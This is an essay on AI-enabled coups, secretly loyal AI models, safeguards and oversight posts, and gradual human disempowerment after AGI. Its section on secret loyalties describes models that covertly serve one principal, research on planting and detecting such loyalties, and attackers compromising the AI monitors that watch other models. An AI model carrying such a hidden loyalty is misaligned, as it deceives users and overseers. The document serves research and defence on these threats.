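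A coup might not remove even half the risk, because the plotter would have to trust AI systems with armed force while cutting out most of the people who could supervise them. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle for dominance could make rivals more reckless. Regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce the same dangers without a dictator. The calculation also depends on valuing political freedom only for its results, but many people think it wrong to deprive almost everyone of a say, however well the ruler behaves.

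### Does slow concentration matter more than a coup?

Hadshar has since put more weight on gradual changes that don't require a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, she said these could also leave a small elite in control of the most important political and economic decisions. Governments now have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay taxes. If most revenue came from AI companies, that reason would weaken, even if elections continued. This scenario overlaps with gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's roles.

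One country could also outgrow the rest. According to figures from the researcher Carl Shulman that Davidson cited, the British Empire's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, helped by its lead in the Industrial Revolution. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output. If AI made its economy grow eightfold relative to the others, its share would rise to about 73%. That would make the country dominant without giving any one person control of it. A coup there would give its leader control of the country, and perhaps of much of the world.

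80,000 Hours reports that the experts it consulted disagree about whether power grabs, economic forces or interference with public understanding matter most, and that each could strengthen the others. For example, great wealth buys political influence, and control of a government makes it easier to gather wealth. But a safeguard against one may not work against another. If an army refused to buy AI that obeys illegal orders, this would block some coups, but it would not stop a company from gaining the same influence legally by becoming the government's main source of revenue.

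## Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup, and who could run them

Forethought makes ten recommendations for preventing an AI-enabled coup, six for AI developers and four for governments. Most fall into five kinds of work: limiting who may use the strongest models, auditing models for secret loyalties, training AI to refuse unlawful orders, overseeing how governments and armies use AI, and sharing access among several parties. Forethought wants all of this in place before AI can give coup plotters real help.

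The paper also admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. It says they should still help, partly because there are some that no one could undo alone, such as contract terms that the software itself enforces, and partly because a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never seriously consider a coup. A safeguard should therefore work best when the person it restrains can't dismiss the people who run it, but few existing arrangements meet this condition.

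### Rules on who may use the strongest models

Inside an AI company, the work starts with a written policy on which staff may run the most capable models, how many copies, and for what purposes. Security engineers then build the policy into the company's systems. The policy matters most for guardrail-free models, which comply with any request. When Forethought posted its report on the Alignment Forum, a reader suggested training refusals in from the start, so that a guardrail-free version never exists. Forethought replied that this was plausible, and that a company could make such a version for a specific test and then delete it.

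Suppose a chief executive asks for 100,000 copies of a model with no guardrails and no record of their work. The company could require two other named employees to agree before the copies start, and could record the request in a log that nobody can edit. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such defences need little new research and that the main bottleneck is putting them into practice. Companies already employ people who can do this, but most security teams guard against thieves and spies, and they report to the executives whom the policy would restrain. Forethought says the protections should hold against senior executives.

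A drill would show whether the safeguards work. An executive would try to get unapproved access, and a reviewer from outside management would check that the attempt failed and that the log recorded it.

Companies also need rules on what they supply to governments. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* asks for work on "red lines" that state which systems a company will provide, on what conditions, and which publicly visible events would change those terms. Lawyers and policy staff could draft these in months. Outsiders can check a published red line against a published contract, but only someone with a security clearance can check it against a classified one.

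### Audits for secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secret loyalty much as Forethought does, as undisclosed service to a particular actor. This actor, called the principal, could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

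That condition matters in the best-known real case. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's information about its own origins. If so, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty under the definition, although users would have seen much the same behaviour if it had.

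Secret loyalties range from narrow ones, where a model takes one fixed action in response to one cue, to broad ones, where it looks for opportunities to help its principal in every conversation and uses its own judgment about how to do so. Researchers have built narrow versions, but nobody yet knows whether current methods could produce a broad one.

Kwon and colleagues propose five directions for research:

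1. **Model organisms.** Researchers build test models with known loyalties, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease.
2. **Existing defences.** They measure how well current methods for finding and removing hidden behaviour work on those models.
3. **Attack feasibility.** They find out which ways of installing a loyalty are practical, so that defenders know what to guard against.
4. **Infrastructure integrity.** They check whether an attacker could also compromise the AI monitors that watch other models.
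5. **Detection and repair after training.** They study whether a model's internal workings reveal that it gives one actor special weight, and whether developers can remove a loyalty without knowing what sets it off.

Early tests have already found some detection methods inadequate.

An auditor's basic technique is to compare a model's responses to inputs that differ in one detail. For example, the auditor might give the model the same contract to review many times, changing only the supplier's name, and check whether one company gets more lenient reviews than its rivals. Forethought also wants auditors to examine the model's training data and training code, which they can do only if the developer gives them access.

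Model organisms let researchers measure how good auditors are at finding secret loyalties. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a secret loyalty, and an audit team never raises a false alarm. If the team finds 8 out of 10 loyalties that other researchers have planted, a clean report lowers the chance from 5% to about 1%. If it finds only 3 out of 10, the chance falls only to about 3.6%, which hardly justifies the cost of the audit. Even the 1% estimate could be too low, because a well-funded plotter might hide a loyalty more carefully than researchers do.

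The research could also help someone plotting a coup. One reader of the summary called it "a very dual use technology". A co-author agreed, but thought researchers could publish their studies of test models without describing how they built the models. He wanted the defences to be mature before anyone makes a real attempt, and knew of no way to develop them that far without practising on artificial cases.

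Secret loyalties are the best example so far of a gap that attracted researchers quickly. Forethought published a warning about them in April 2025. About a year later, Kwon and colleagues had a definition and an agenda, which they presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In June 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *AI Integrity*, a report on defending against backdoors and secret loyalties. Longview made the subject a priority area the same year.

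Research on the subject probably moved fast because machine-learning researchers could start with skills and models they already had, and needed nobody's permission. Some of the people involved were also already in the field. The summary thanks Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the 2025 report. Formation Research, the two-person organisation in McAleese's count, hosts the full paper. But only developers can give the access needed to audit the models that companies sell and governments use, and that work has not made comparable progress.

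### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, it could also take over their role of refusing illegal orders. Building a system that does this is partly legal work, and Longview lists questions that are still unsettled. One is whether an AI should refuse an order that looks valid but that it predicts a court would strike down. Others are whether it should refuse an order that is lawful at home but breaks international law, or one that would help someone break the law later.

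Lawyers would write test cases from such questions, and engineers would train models on some and test them on the rest. One case might be an order to surround a parliament building under emergency powers that expired the day before.

Wrongful refusals of lawful orders are a serious obstacle. Suppose an army's AI receives 10,000 orders, one of them unlawful, and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful ones. It would refuse about 100 lawful orders for the one unlawful order it could stop, and commanders would soon want the feature turned off. A more acceptable design might apply only to rare and grave orders, such as using force inside the country, and hold them until a second authority outside the chain of command approved them. Longview also suggests giving AI systems in government a way to report illegal requests.

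Developers already write model specifications, which describe how a model should behave, and Forethought wants these documents to include rules against helping with a coup. Governments can also set terms as buyers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality first, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. A contract could similarly require models to refuse unlawful orders, but it could just as well require them to obey the head of state.

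Forethought recommends that several independent groups test whether models follow their specifications. The groups need to test the version that an agency or army uses, because a military version may be trained differently from the public one. A system that always obeys the law would still offer little protection against an elected leader who changes the law first.

### Oversight of government and military use

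Forethought proposes that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers and that no one person command enough of them to stage a coup. Davidson thought 10% of an automated force might be enough if the rest did nothing. Keeping every commander below that share would take at least eleven separate chains of command, and in the United States the president would still command all of them. The limit therefore restrains generals and defence officials, but to restrain a president, Congress would probably have to require someone else's approval for certain uses of force.

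Most of the daily work would be reading records. Longview suggests that the law should require agencies to keep their AI chat logs, and the step-by-step records of what their AI agents do, as official records. It also wants better tools for inspectors general, the watchdogs within government departments, and for the legislative committees that oversee those departments. Their staff would look for partisan uses of AI, or for a unit whose AI systems had begun to take orders from outside the normal chain of command. They would need security clearances and a legal right to see the records. They would also need their own AI, because nobody could read the output of thousands of agents unaided.

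The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI that meets at least once every three months. Its tasks include studying how people could override an AI system and how adversaries might use artificial general intelligence. The Deputy Secretary of Defense must report by 31 January 2027. The work on overrides could be useful against a coup, but the committee belongs to the department whose use of AI most needs watching, and the threats it must analyse are foreign.

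Good oversight would produce evidence that a legislator could check, such as the largest share of autonomous forces that any one person controls and a list of cases in which an overseer asked for records and didn't get them.

### Sharing access among several parties

A plotter with exclusive use of the strongest AI loses that advantage if a legislature, rival companies and independent auditors have it too. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, including Congress and auditors. Limiting access to trusted parties is a compromise, because terrorists might use widely shared models to make weapons. Someone has to choose the parties, vet them and give each enough computing power to make the access useful.

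In 2026 companies and the US government began to share access to AI models, though mainly for cybersecurity. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to a model before its release. Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model (Fortune, 2026).

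The wider group of Mythos users makes exclusive access less likely. The effect of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, is harder to judge. It lets defenders prepare, but it also gives the executive branch a month's lead over anyone who has to wait for the public release. Its stated policy is to harden information systems against external threats and protect intellectual property from adversaries, which doesn't cover misuse by officials who receive early access.

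The public also can't read the terms of the voluntary framework that supports the order. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Publication would let Congress and rival developers see who gets a model early and what they may do with it.

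One useful measure of sharing is the time between a company's first use of a model and the first use by an independent party of equal standing. A rule that only requires sharing 30 days before release misses much of this period. A company could use a model internally for six months, then share it for the month before release, and fully comply.

### Why nobody owns the whole

Each safeguard depends on access that a possible plotter controls. Company leaders control the training systems and the logs, presidents and ministers control what the government buys, and the military controls its own networks. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another LessWrong post, argues that company leaders are unusually well placed to make an AI secretly loyal to them, because they have access, cover for unusual activity, and enough time in power to benefit. The author also expects several states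 to have agents inside AI companies by the time AI automates AI research.

*AI Integrity* includes insiders in its table of attackers, but describes them as limited to their own access and expertise, with motives such as ideology or personal grievance. This description fits an engineer much better than a chief executive who can tell the security team what to do.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman develop the same point about the US government in a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. They say that every institution now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, including the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and the testing teams of individual agencies. These bodies have good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but not the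 same reason to look for one that favours the president.

The executive can also pressure developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for AI chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues add that officials may never need to make a threat, since a company that expects faster approval or a better contract might adjust its models without being asked. They cite no case in which an official has asked a developer for a secret loyalty. Their precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media platforms to remove posts. An appeals court found this unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

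Their remedy is a technical team under Congress, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. The law would let the team test the models that government offices use, and the team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until the team exists, they want independent researchers to audit commercial models, which many officials also use. Companies might welcome these audits, because a company asked by an official to build in a hidden objective could refuse on the grounds that it expects outsiders to find it.

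An evaluator under Congress would also have weaknesses. A majority loyal to the president could cut its budget or choose its director, and the executive could withhold classified systems, which audits of commercial models wouldn't cover. Still, someone plotting a coup would have to deceive or capture two bodies that answer to different people. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos, already provides some scrutiny from outside the US executive, but it has no right to inspect the systems American agencies use.

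Giving the whole task to one powerful body would create another danger. 80,000 Hours points out that government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by a company harder but one by officials easier. Longview warns that tools for verifying how a company trained a model could help a state control the training. The work is therefore divided among rivals partly on purpose, but nobody has the job of noticing which parts are missing.

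### What the White House accord covers

In late September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers:

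- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work.
- An external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

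On 3 December administration officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed dates with them. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and will have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date. *EUA*, a report on the same meeting in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for auditing standards.

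Some of the accord's measures could help against a coup. The board committee is the most promising because it ranks above the chief executive, although it would have little power in a company whose chief executive also controls most of the shareholders' votes. Its deadline is also the least firm. The external auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, so it could miss a secret loyalty if none of those controls is designed to detect one. The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. Each company hires its own auditor and could presumably replace one that asked unwelcome questions.

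None of the four layers limits what the government may do with the models. They also do not settle who inside a company may use its strongest systems, whether military AI must refuse unlawful orders, or whether Congress or the courts should have access. Under the accord, parts of company safety now have someone responsible for them, but no one is responsible for most of the work of preventing a coup.

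### People and money

80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on extreme power concentration, at "a handful of organisations", and even fewer do it full time. It advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people ideas, or convince rivals that they must seize power before somebody else does. The small headcount may therefore partly reflect caution. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for anyone well placed to help, and considers audits and transparency safer subjects than detailed accounts of how a coup might work.

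The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, offered funding before Forethought published its report. It began reviewing applications in July 2024 and has since allocated the funds. Its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* reports 13 awards from a total of up to $4 million, an average of at most about $308,000. The recipients include journalists investigating AI companies' political influence, a project on antitrust and national security, and Formation Research, which is developing ways to assess whether an AI system could help lock a regime in. These projects study power concentration broadly, and most of those the institute describes would not enable anyone to check a model or a military system.

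Until 1 February 2026, people could use Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* to seek seed funding, consulting contracts, introductions to funders, expert advice and help with setting up an organisation. Applicants didn't need a project in mind, but Forethought was looking for expertise in fields such as information security, national security and AI auditing, and a willingness to take very advanced AI seriously.

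Longview's call is the largest attempt to staff the area. Longview expected typical grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. A grant at the top of both ranges would total $3 million, three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's whole programme. If one employee costs $200,000 a year including overheads, a typical grant would pay for between half a post and ten posts. A separate track supports individuals, usually for about three months, while they move into the field.

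Five of Longview's twelve priority areas match work described above: AI integrity and secret loyalties, company policies, law-following AI, oversight of government, and autonomous weapons. The others are foundational research, monitoring of events, mass surveillance, political economy, AI tools for citizens, computing capacity in democracies, and field-building. Applications closed on 2 July 2026, and Longview's page for the call still listed no recipients in late November. Longview had said it would assess proposals as they came in, so it may have made awards without announcing them.

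### The posts that would have to exist

| Post | Employer | Access or authority | What would show results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controller at each leading AI company | The company, but answering to an independent board committee | Power to refuse executives, and logs that nobody can edit | Drills in which executives fail to get unapproved access |
| Loyalty auditor | Several bodies that the developer can't dismiss | The model, its training data and its training code | A published success rate on planted loyalties |
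| Tester of law-following AI | An independent group of lawyers and engineers | The version that agencies and armies use | Error rates on both lawful and unlawful orders |
| Evaluator of models in government | Congress | A legal right to test, including classified systems | Regular reports to Congress |
| Overseer of military AI | An inspector general or a legislative committee | Security clearance and records of orders | A figure for the largest force under one person's command |
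| Monitor of access and agreements | A non-profit or a newspaper | Public records and sources inside companies and government | A public list of who has which model, and since when |

Filling every post in the table would take 55 people, assuming teams of five and an access team at each of the accord's six signatories. That is more than the few dozen people 80,000 Hours knows of who work on the whole problem, but far fewer than the about 1,000 who work on alignment and control.

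Money alone would fill only some of these posts. A grant could pay for the monitor within weeks, and for auditors who practise on test models. But the access controller needs a board willing to overrule its chief executive, and the evaluator needs an act of Congress. Without those decisions, new funding will go mostly to the people with the least view into what companies and governments are doing.

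## Keeping people's influence once AI can do most work

Even without a coup, ordinary people could lose their influence through a long series of lawful decisions, as companies and governments find that they no longer need human workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Post-AGI governance means the institutions and rules of a society in which AI can do most work. Its central problem is how people could keep a say when they have little left to bargain with.

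People have a good deal of influence today because employers and the state still depend on their work, taxes and cooperation. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that democracy spread because of competition more than moral enlightenment. In his account, countries that educated ordinary people and shared power with them became richer and better able to fight wars. If AI did the work and the fighting, competition would no longer favour countries that treated their people well.

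### Feedback loops in the economy, the state and culture

Duvenaud co-wrote the best-known account of this danger, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that two kinds of influence keep large social systems roughly in line with what people want. People control the systems openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

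In the economy, the loop starts when a company replaces staff with cheaper AI. Its rivals have to follow or lose customers. As wages become a smaller share of all income, workers account for a smaller share of spending, and companies have more reason to serve other buyers, such as governments and other automated companies. Companies spend their profits on more AI, which replaces more staff. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might at first grow richer while their share of the economy fell. In absolute disempowerment, they might later struggle to afford land, energy and food because automated industries could pay more for the same resources.

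The state depends on its citizens for taxes and staff, and AI could weaken both kinds of dependence. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose its financial reason to look after citizens, as Hadshar warned, and would have more reason to protect those companies. AI officials and police would make it less dependent on people's consent. Laws written and applied by AI could also become too complicated for citizens to follow or contest, which would be a reason to hand even more of the work to AI.

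Culture is harder to describe in this way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would not usually last. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas themselves, and some people already treat them as companions. Kulveit and colleagues worry that ideas could then spread even if they harmed people, including the idea that AI should have more authority. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University has studied empirically how text from language models changes what people write. When models then learn from that writing, a belief or practice can become entrenched. The evidence on the first step makes this mechanism more plausible, but it is far from showing that a whole culture would turn against its members' interests.

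The loops also strengthen one another. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying, a government that relied on those profits could relax the rules on automation, and people in a culture full of AI advisers might see nothing wrong with either. The state could tax the companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this "shifts the burden" from the economy to the state. If wages no longer protect people, they depend on a government that answers to them, at a time when it needs them less.

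### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus more narrowly on the incentives of governments and companies. They compare AI with oil. Some resource-rich countries neglect their citizens because the state's money doesn't come from taxing people's work. Drago and Laine expect AI to give every powerful actor a similar source of income.

A made-up budget shows how the incentive could reverse. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and spends 5% of its revenue on schools. If closing the schools would eventually make people 10% less productive, revenue would fall by 8%, which is more than the schools cost. Now suppose that AI companies pay most of the taxes, and taxes on people's work bring in only 5% of revenue. Closing the schools would then reduce revenue by only 0.5% but still save 5%. A government that cared only about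 money would keep the schools in the first case and close them in the second.

Real governments care about other things too, and Norway shows that a country can grow rich on oil without neglecting its people. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. This suggests that good institutions can resist the resource curse if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway is only a partial test for AI, because oil replaced some of the state's other revenue but not the people who taught, kept order and staffed the ministries. AI might replace them too.

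Drago and Laine also describe how companies might get to that point, which they call pyramid replacement. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee, for $10,000 a year. Most companies would first stop hiring juniors, then dismiss lower-level staff in the next recession, then work upwards until only senior executives remained. A few boards might replace the executives too. They limit this forecast mainly to large white-collar companies and call its last stage their most speculative. Unions, regulation, sceptical managers and the high cost of running AI could slow the process.

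Governments might also neglect their citizens because of pressure from other countries. At a workshop on life after AGI in July 2025, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on cases where competition pushed states to treat their own people badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. According to Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Patell found that with only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare. This counts against the idea that competition always destroys welfare, but it may not hold for a dozen states, or when companies compete with states.

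### Would ownership, votes or AI advisers be enough?

Many people could live without wages if they owned part of the AI economy, such as shares in an automated factory, which would give them an income and a vote at shareholders' meetings. But Kulveit and colleagues draw on the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital will not prevent disempowerment. Owners have little control over their wealth if they can no longer follow what their AI managers do with it. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, so it can't protect people from a state that is no longer accountable to them.

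Even owners whose property is safe could lose influence if they spend what they earn. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. One household spends half its return, while an investor with the same starting wealth reinvests everything. After 20 years, the household has nearly seven times its starting wealth, but the investor has 38 times as much as at the start, so the household has less than a fifth of the investor's wealth. Joe Carlsmith raised an extreme version of this problem in his keynote at the July workshop, when he asked whether anyone could compete with "locusts", which would use all their resources to multiply as fast as possible.

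The vote is a better protection in one respect, because people don't have to produce anything to have it. Retired people mostly don't work or fight, yet in many democracies they have secured good pensions and a great deal of attention from politicians. But they also have allies among workers, who would object if the state abandoned their parents and who mostly expect to retire one day. If nobody worked, there would be no such allies. There would also be fewer officials and soldiers to obey an election result, and AI systems would have to obey it in their place.

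If everyone had a capable AI adviser that was loyal to them, it might help them foresee a loss of influence, for example by explaining a complicated law or warning that a popular policy would leave them powerless in ten years. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument still applies if people understand the danger and can't escape it alone. An executive who follows an adviser's recommendation to keep human staff may lose the company to a rival who dismisses them, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals.

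Advisers would therefore be most useful for reaching agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could negotiate for rivals who don't trust each other. Each side could tell its delegate its secrets, and the delegates would report only the final deal and forget the rest. How convincing the disempowerment argument is depends largely on whether such agreements would work. Good advisers might be enough to prevent most of the loss if companies and governments could agree to limit harmful competition and check that the others complied. Without such agreements, even wise advisers would not remove the pressure to automate.

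Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in history new technologies have met movements, counter-movements and sudden changes of opinion. People also act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a political upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

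Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility, and that forecasts should allow for revolt. But he doesn't show that a revolt would succeed. Past movements usually won with the help of people the authorities needed, such as strikers, conscripts and taxpayers, and that need may disappear. A frightened government might even respond to unrest by automating its police sooner. His own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, where early choices become hard to reverse. These points suggest that opposition matters most while people's work is still necessary.

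### Who would own AI, and how people would share the income

A country could buy its citizens a stake in the AI economy. A reader of *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* pointed MacAskill to an idea from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on new technologies. National and regional funds would hold shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to every citizen. The designers of such a fund would have to decide when it buys, how it pays, who votes its shares, and whether citizens can sell their stake. Allowing sales may soon leave many poor people with no stake, while banning them would make the stake more like a state benefit.

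The main weakness is that a government could stop the dividends or use the fund's votes for its own purposes. Having citizens elect the trustees separately would make this harder, but the trustees would still depend on the government obeying the courts. The fund also does nothing for people in countries without much AI industry, unless those countries buy shares abroad early. Paying all 8 billion people in the world ten dollars a day would cost about $29 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the world economy now produces. This would be much easier to afford if AI multiplied output, but the countries that received the gains would have to agree to share them.

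Kulveit and colleagues discuss a tax on revenue from AI, which could pay people an income and support human participation in the economy. A finance ministry could introduce it faster than a fund because it wouldn't have to buy shares. But companies might move to countries without the tax, and a state that relied on it would have the incentive that Drago and Laine fear. Like a fund, a tax can therefore replace people's income without replacing the bargaining power that came with earning it.

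Drago and Laine want to preserve more of that bargaining power. Their programme has three parts: protect the world against AI catastrophes so that there is less reason to centralise control, put AI in the hands of ordinary people, and make institutions more democratic. In the short term they favour tools that make people better at their work over tools that replace them. But in their own forecast, companies replace people because keeping them involved slows the AI down and makes the results worse. To prevent this, assistive tools would have to make people working with AI outperform AI working alone, or governments would have to subsidise the tools indefinitely.

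### How votes could keep their force

Elections could continue while important decisions moved elsewhere. If AI systems drafted, negotiated and enforced thousands of rules a day, a parliament that met weekly could only approve summaries of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests as fast as other AI systems operate. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation also discussed delegates at the July workshop.

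A town might try this on its budget. Each resident would tell a delegate what they cared about, the delegates would bargain over hundreds of proposals, and the residents would vote on the result. Researchers could interview a sample of residents at length and see how often their delegates had taken the positions they themselves took after studying the same proposals.

But this check becomes harder as decisions become more complicated. A resident who can't understand a proposal can't easily tell whether the delegate represented them well, so influence passes to whoever trained the delegate. Using several competing suppliers would help against deliberate bias, but less against mistakes they all share. Giving AI systems themselves the vote would create another danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a rule of one vote per AI instance would favour whichever system copied itself fastest.

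The opposite approach is to slow some decisions down. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes requiring people to deliberate over certain major decisions themselves, even when AI would decide more efficiently, so that they don't lose the ability. He accepts that this would waste resources. The simulations in his short workshop paper can't show how much waste would be worthwhile, and a country that deliberated over its defence for a month would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. The rule looks more practical for constitutional changes, where a delay does little harm, than for a crisis.

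### How to avoid locking in early decisions

The people who design the first institutions of this kind will probably make mistakes. MacAskill therefore proposes that any major new institution should be temporary, with a clause that ends it after a set period unless its members reauthorise it. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements came into force four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

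Nine years could be far too long during an intelligence explosion. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the interim agreements would have to last through about 90 years' worth of inventions. A clause could instead tie the renewal date to a measure of progress, such as AI's share of national income, but members would then argue about the measurement.

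A fixed end date weakens good rules as well as bad ones. If a treaty gives every member a share of the income from AI, a country that has become dominant by the time the treaty expires can let it lapse. One answer is to make the protections permanent and the powers temporary, so that a supervisory body must seek renewal but citizens' dividends continue. Lawyers would have to separate the two in advance, and a dominant country might ignore both.

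### Who works on these questions

Most of the visible activity has come from a series of workshops. The first, Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria, took place on 14 July 2025 with support from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Besides the talks already mentioned, Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust spoke about where AI might concentrate wealth, Fazl Barez of Oxford about which AI capabilities help states and which help citizens, and Kirthana Singh Khurana about what people who want to align AI could learn from company law.

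After the workshop, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. He thought the best plan was basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He hoped the event would make more people realise how little planning there was, but worried it would instead make people think experts had the problem under control. He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was outside the group, had reached a similar view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He accepted Kulveit and colleagues' argument and knew of no good solution.

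The subject has since gained some academic standing. A version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The organisers announced a second workshop for 3 December 2025 in San Diego, timed to overlap with NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, listed a talk by Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, on concrete mechanisms for a slow loss of control.

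The third workshop was planned for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* listed its themes as political economy, the role of AI in society, and cultural and moral change. The listed speakers included Samuel Hammond on statecraft after AGI and Anton Leicht on "The Permanent Periphery". Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was to speak on "A typical, reasonably-good future". Judging by its title, his talk was to address what Duvenaud had found missing ten months earlier.

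Outside the workshops, Luke Drago has co-founded the company Workshop Labs and explained its approach to privacy on the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded *The Intelligence Curse (Sections 1-3)* for its students. Some work with "post-AGI" in its name is about subjects other than governance. For example, P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, held at the ICLR conference in April 2026, was about which scientific research would remain relevant.

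Workshops are useful at this stage because an economist and a machine-learning researcher can find out in an afternoon that they mean different things by "ownership". They are a poor way to finish a proposal, though. Most of the talks in July 2025 lasted five to eight minutes, and the speakers then returned to other jobs. A company can add products and a course can add recruits, but neither can commit a government to a new tax or voting system.

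### Should the work wait for better AI?

The main reason to leave these questions alone is that later AI may answer them better. A system that surpassed the best economists could quickly design a tax using facts about the AI economy that nobody has today, while work done now might rest on assumptions that prove wrong. A well-designed dividend fund will also be of no use if AI systems turn out to be misaligned, so people who expect AGI soon have a reason to work on alignment first and leave the rest to aligned AI.

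MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They would leave a question to superintelligence if nothing important is lost by waiting, but they argue that several kinds of decision can't wait:

- Some problems arrive before AI is good enough to solve them. Companies may replace much of their staff with systems that are excellent at office work and poor at designing constitutions.
- Some decisions set precedents. The first law on who owns the output of AI agents may shape every later one.
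- Some solutions take years whatever the quality of the advice, because legislatures must pass laws and countries must ratify treaties.
- Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win.

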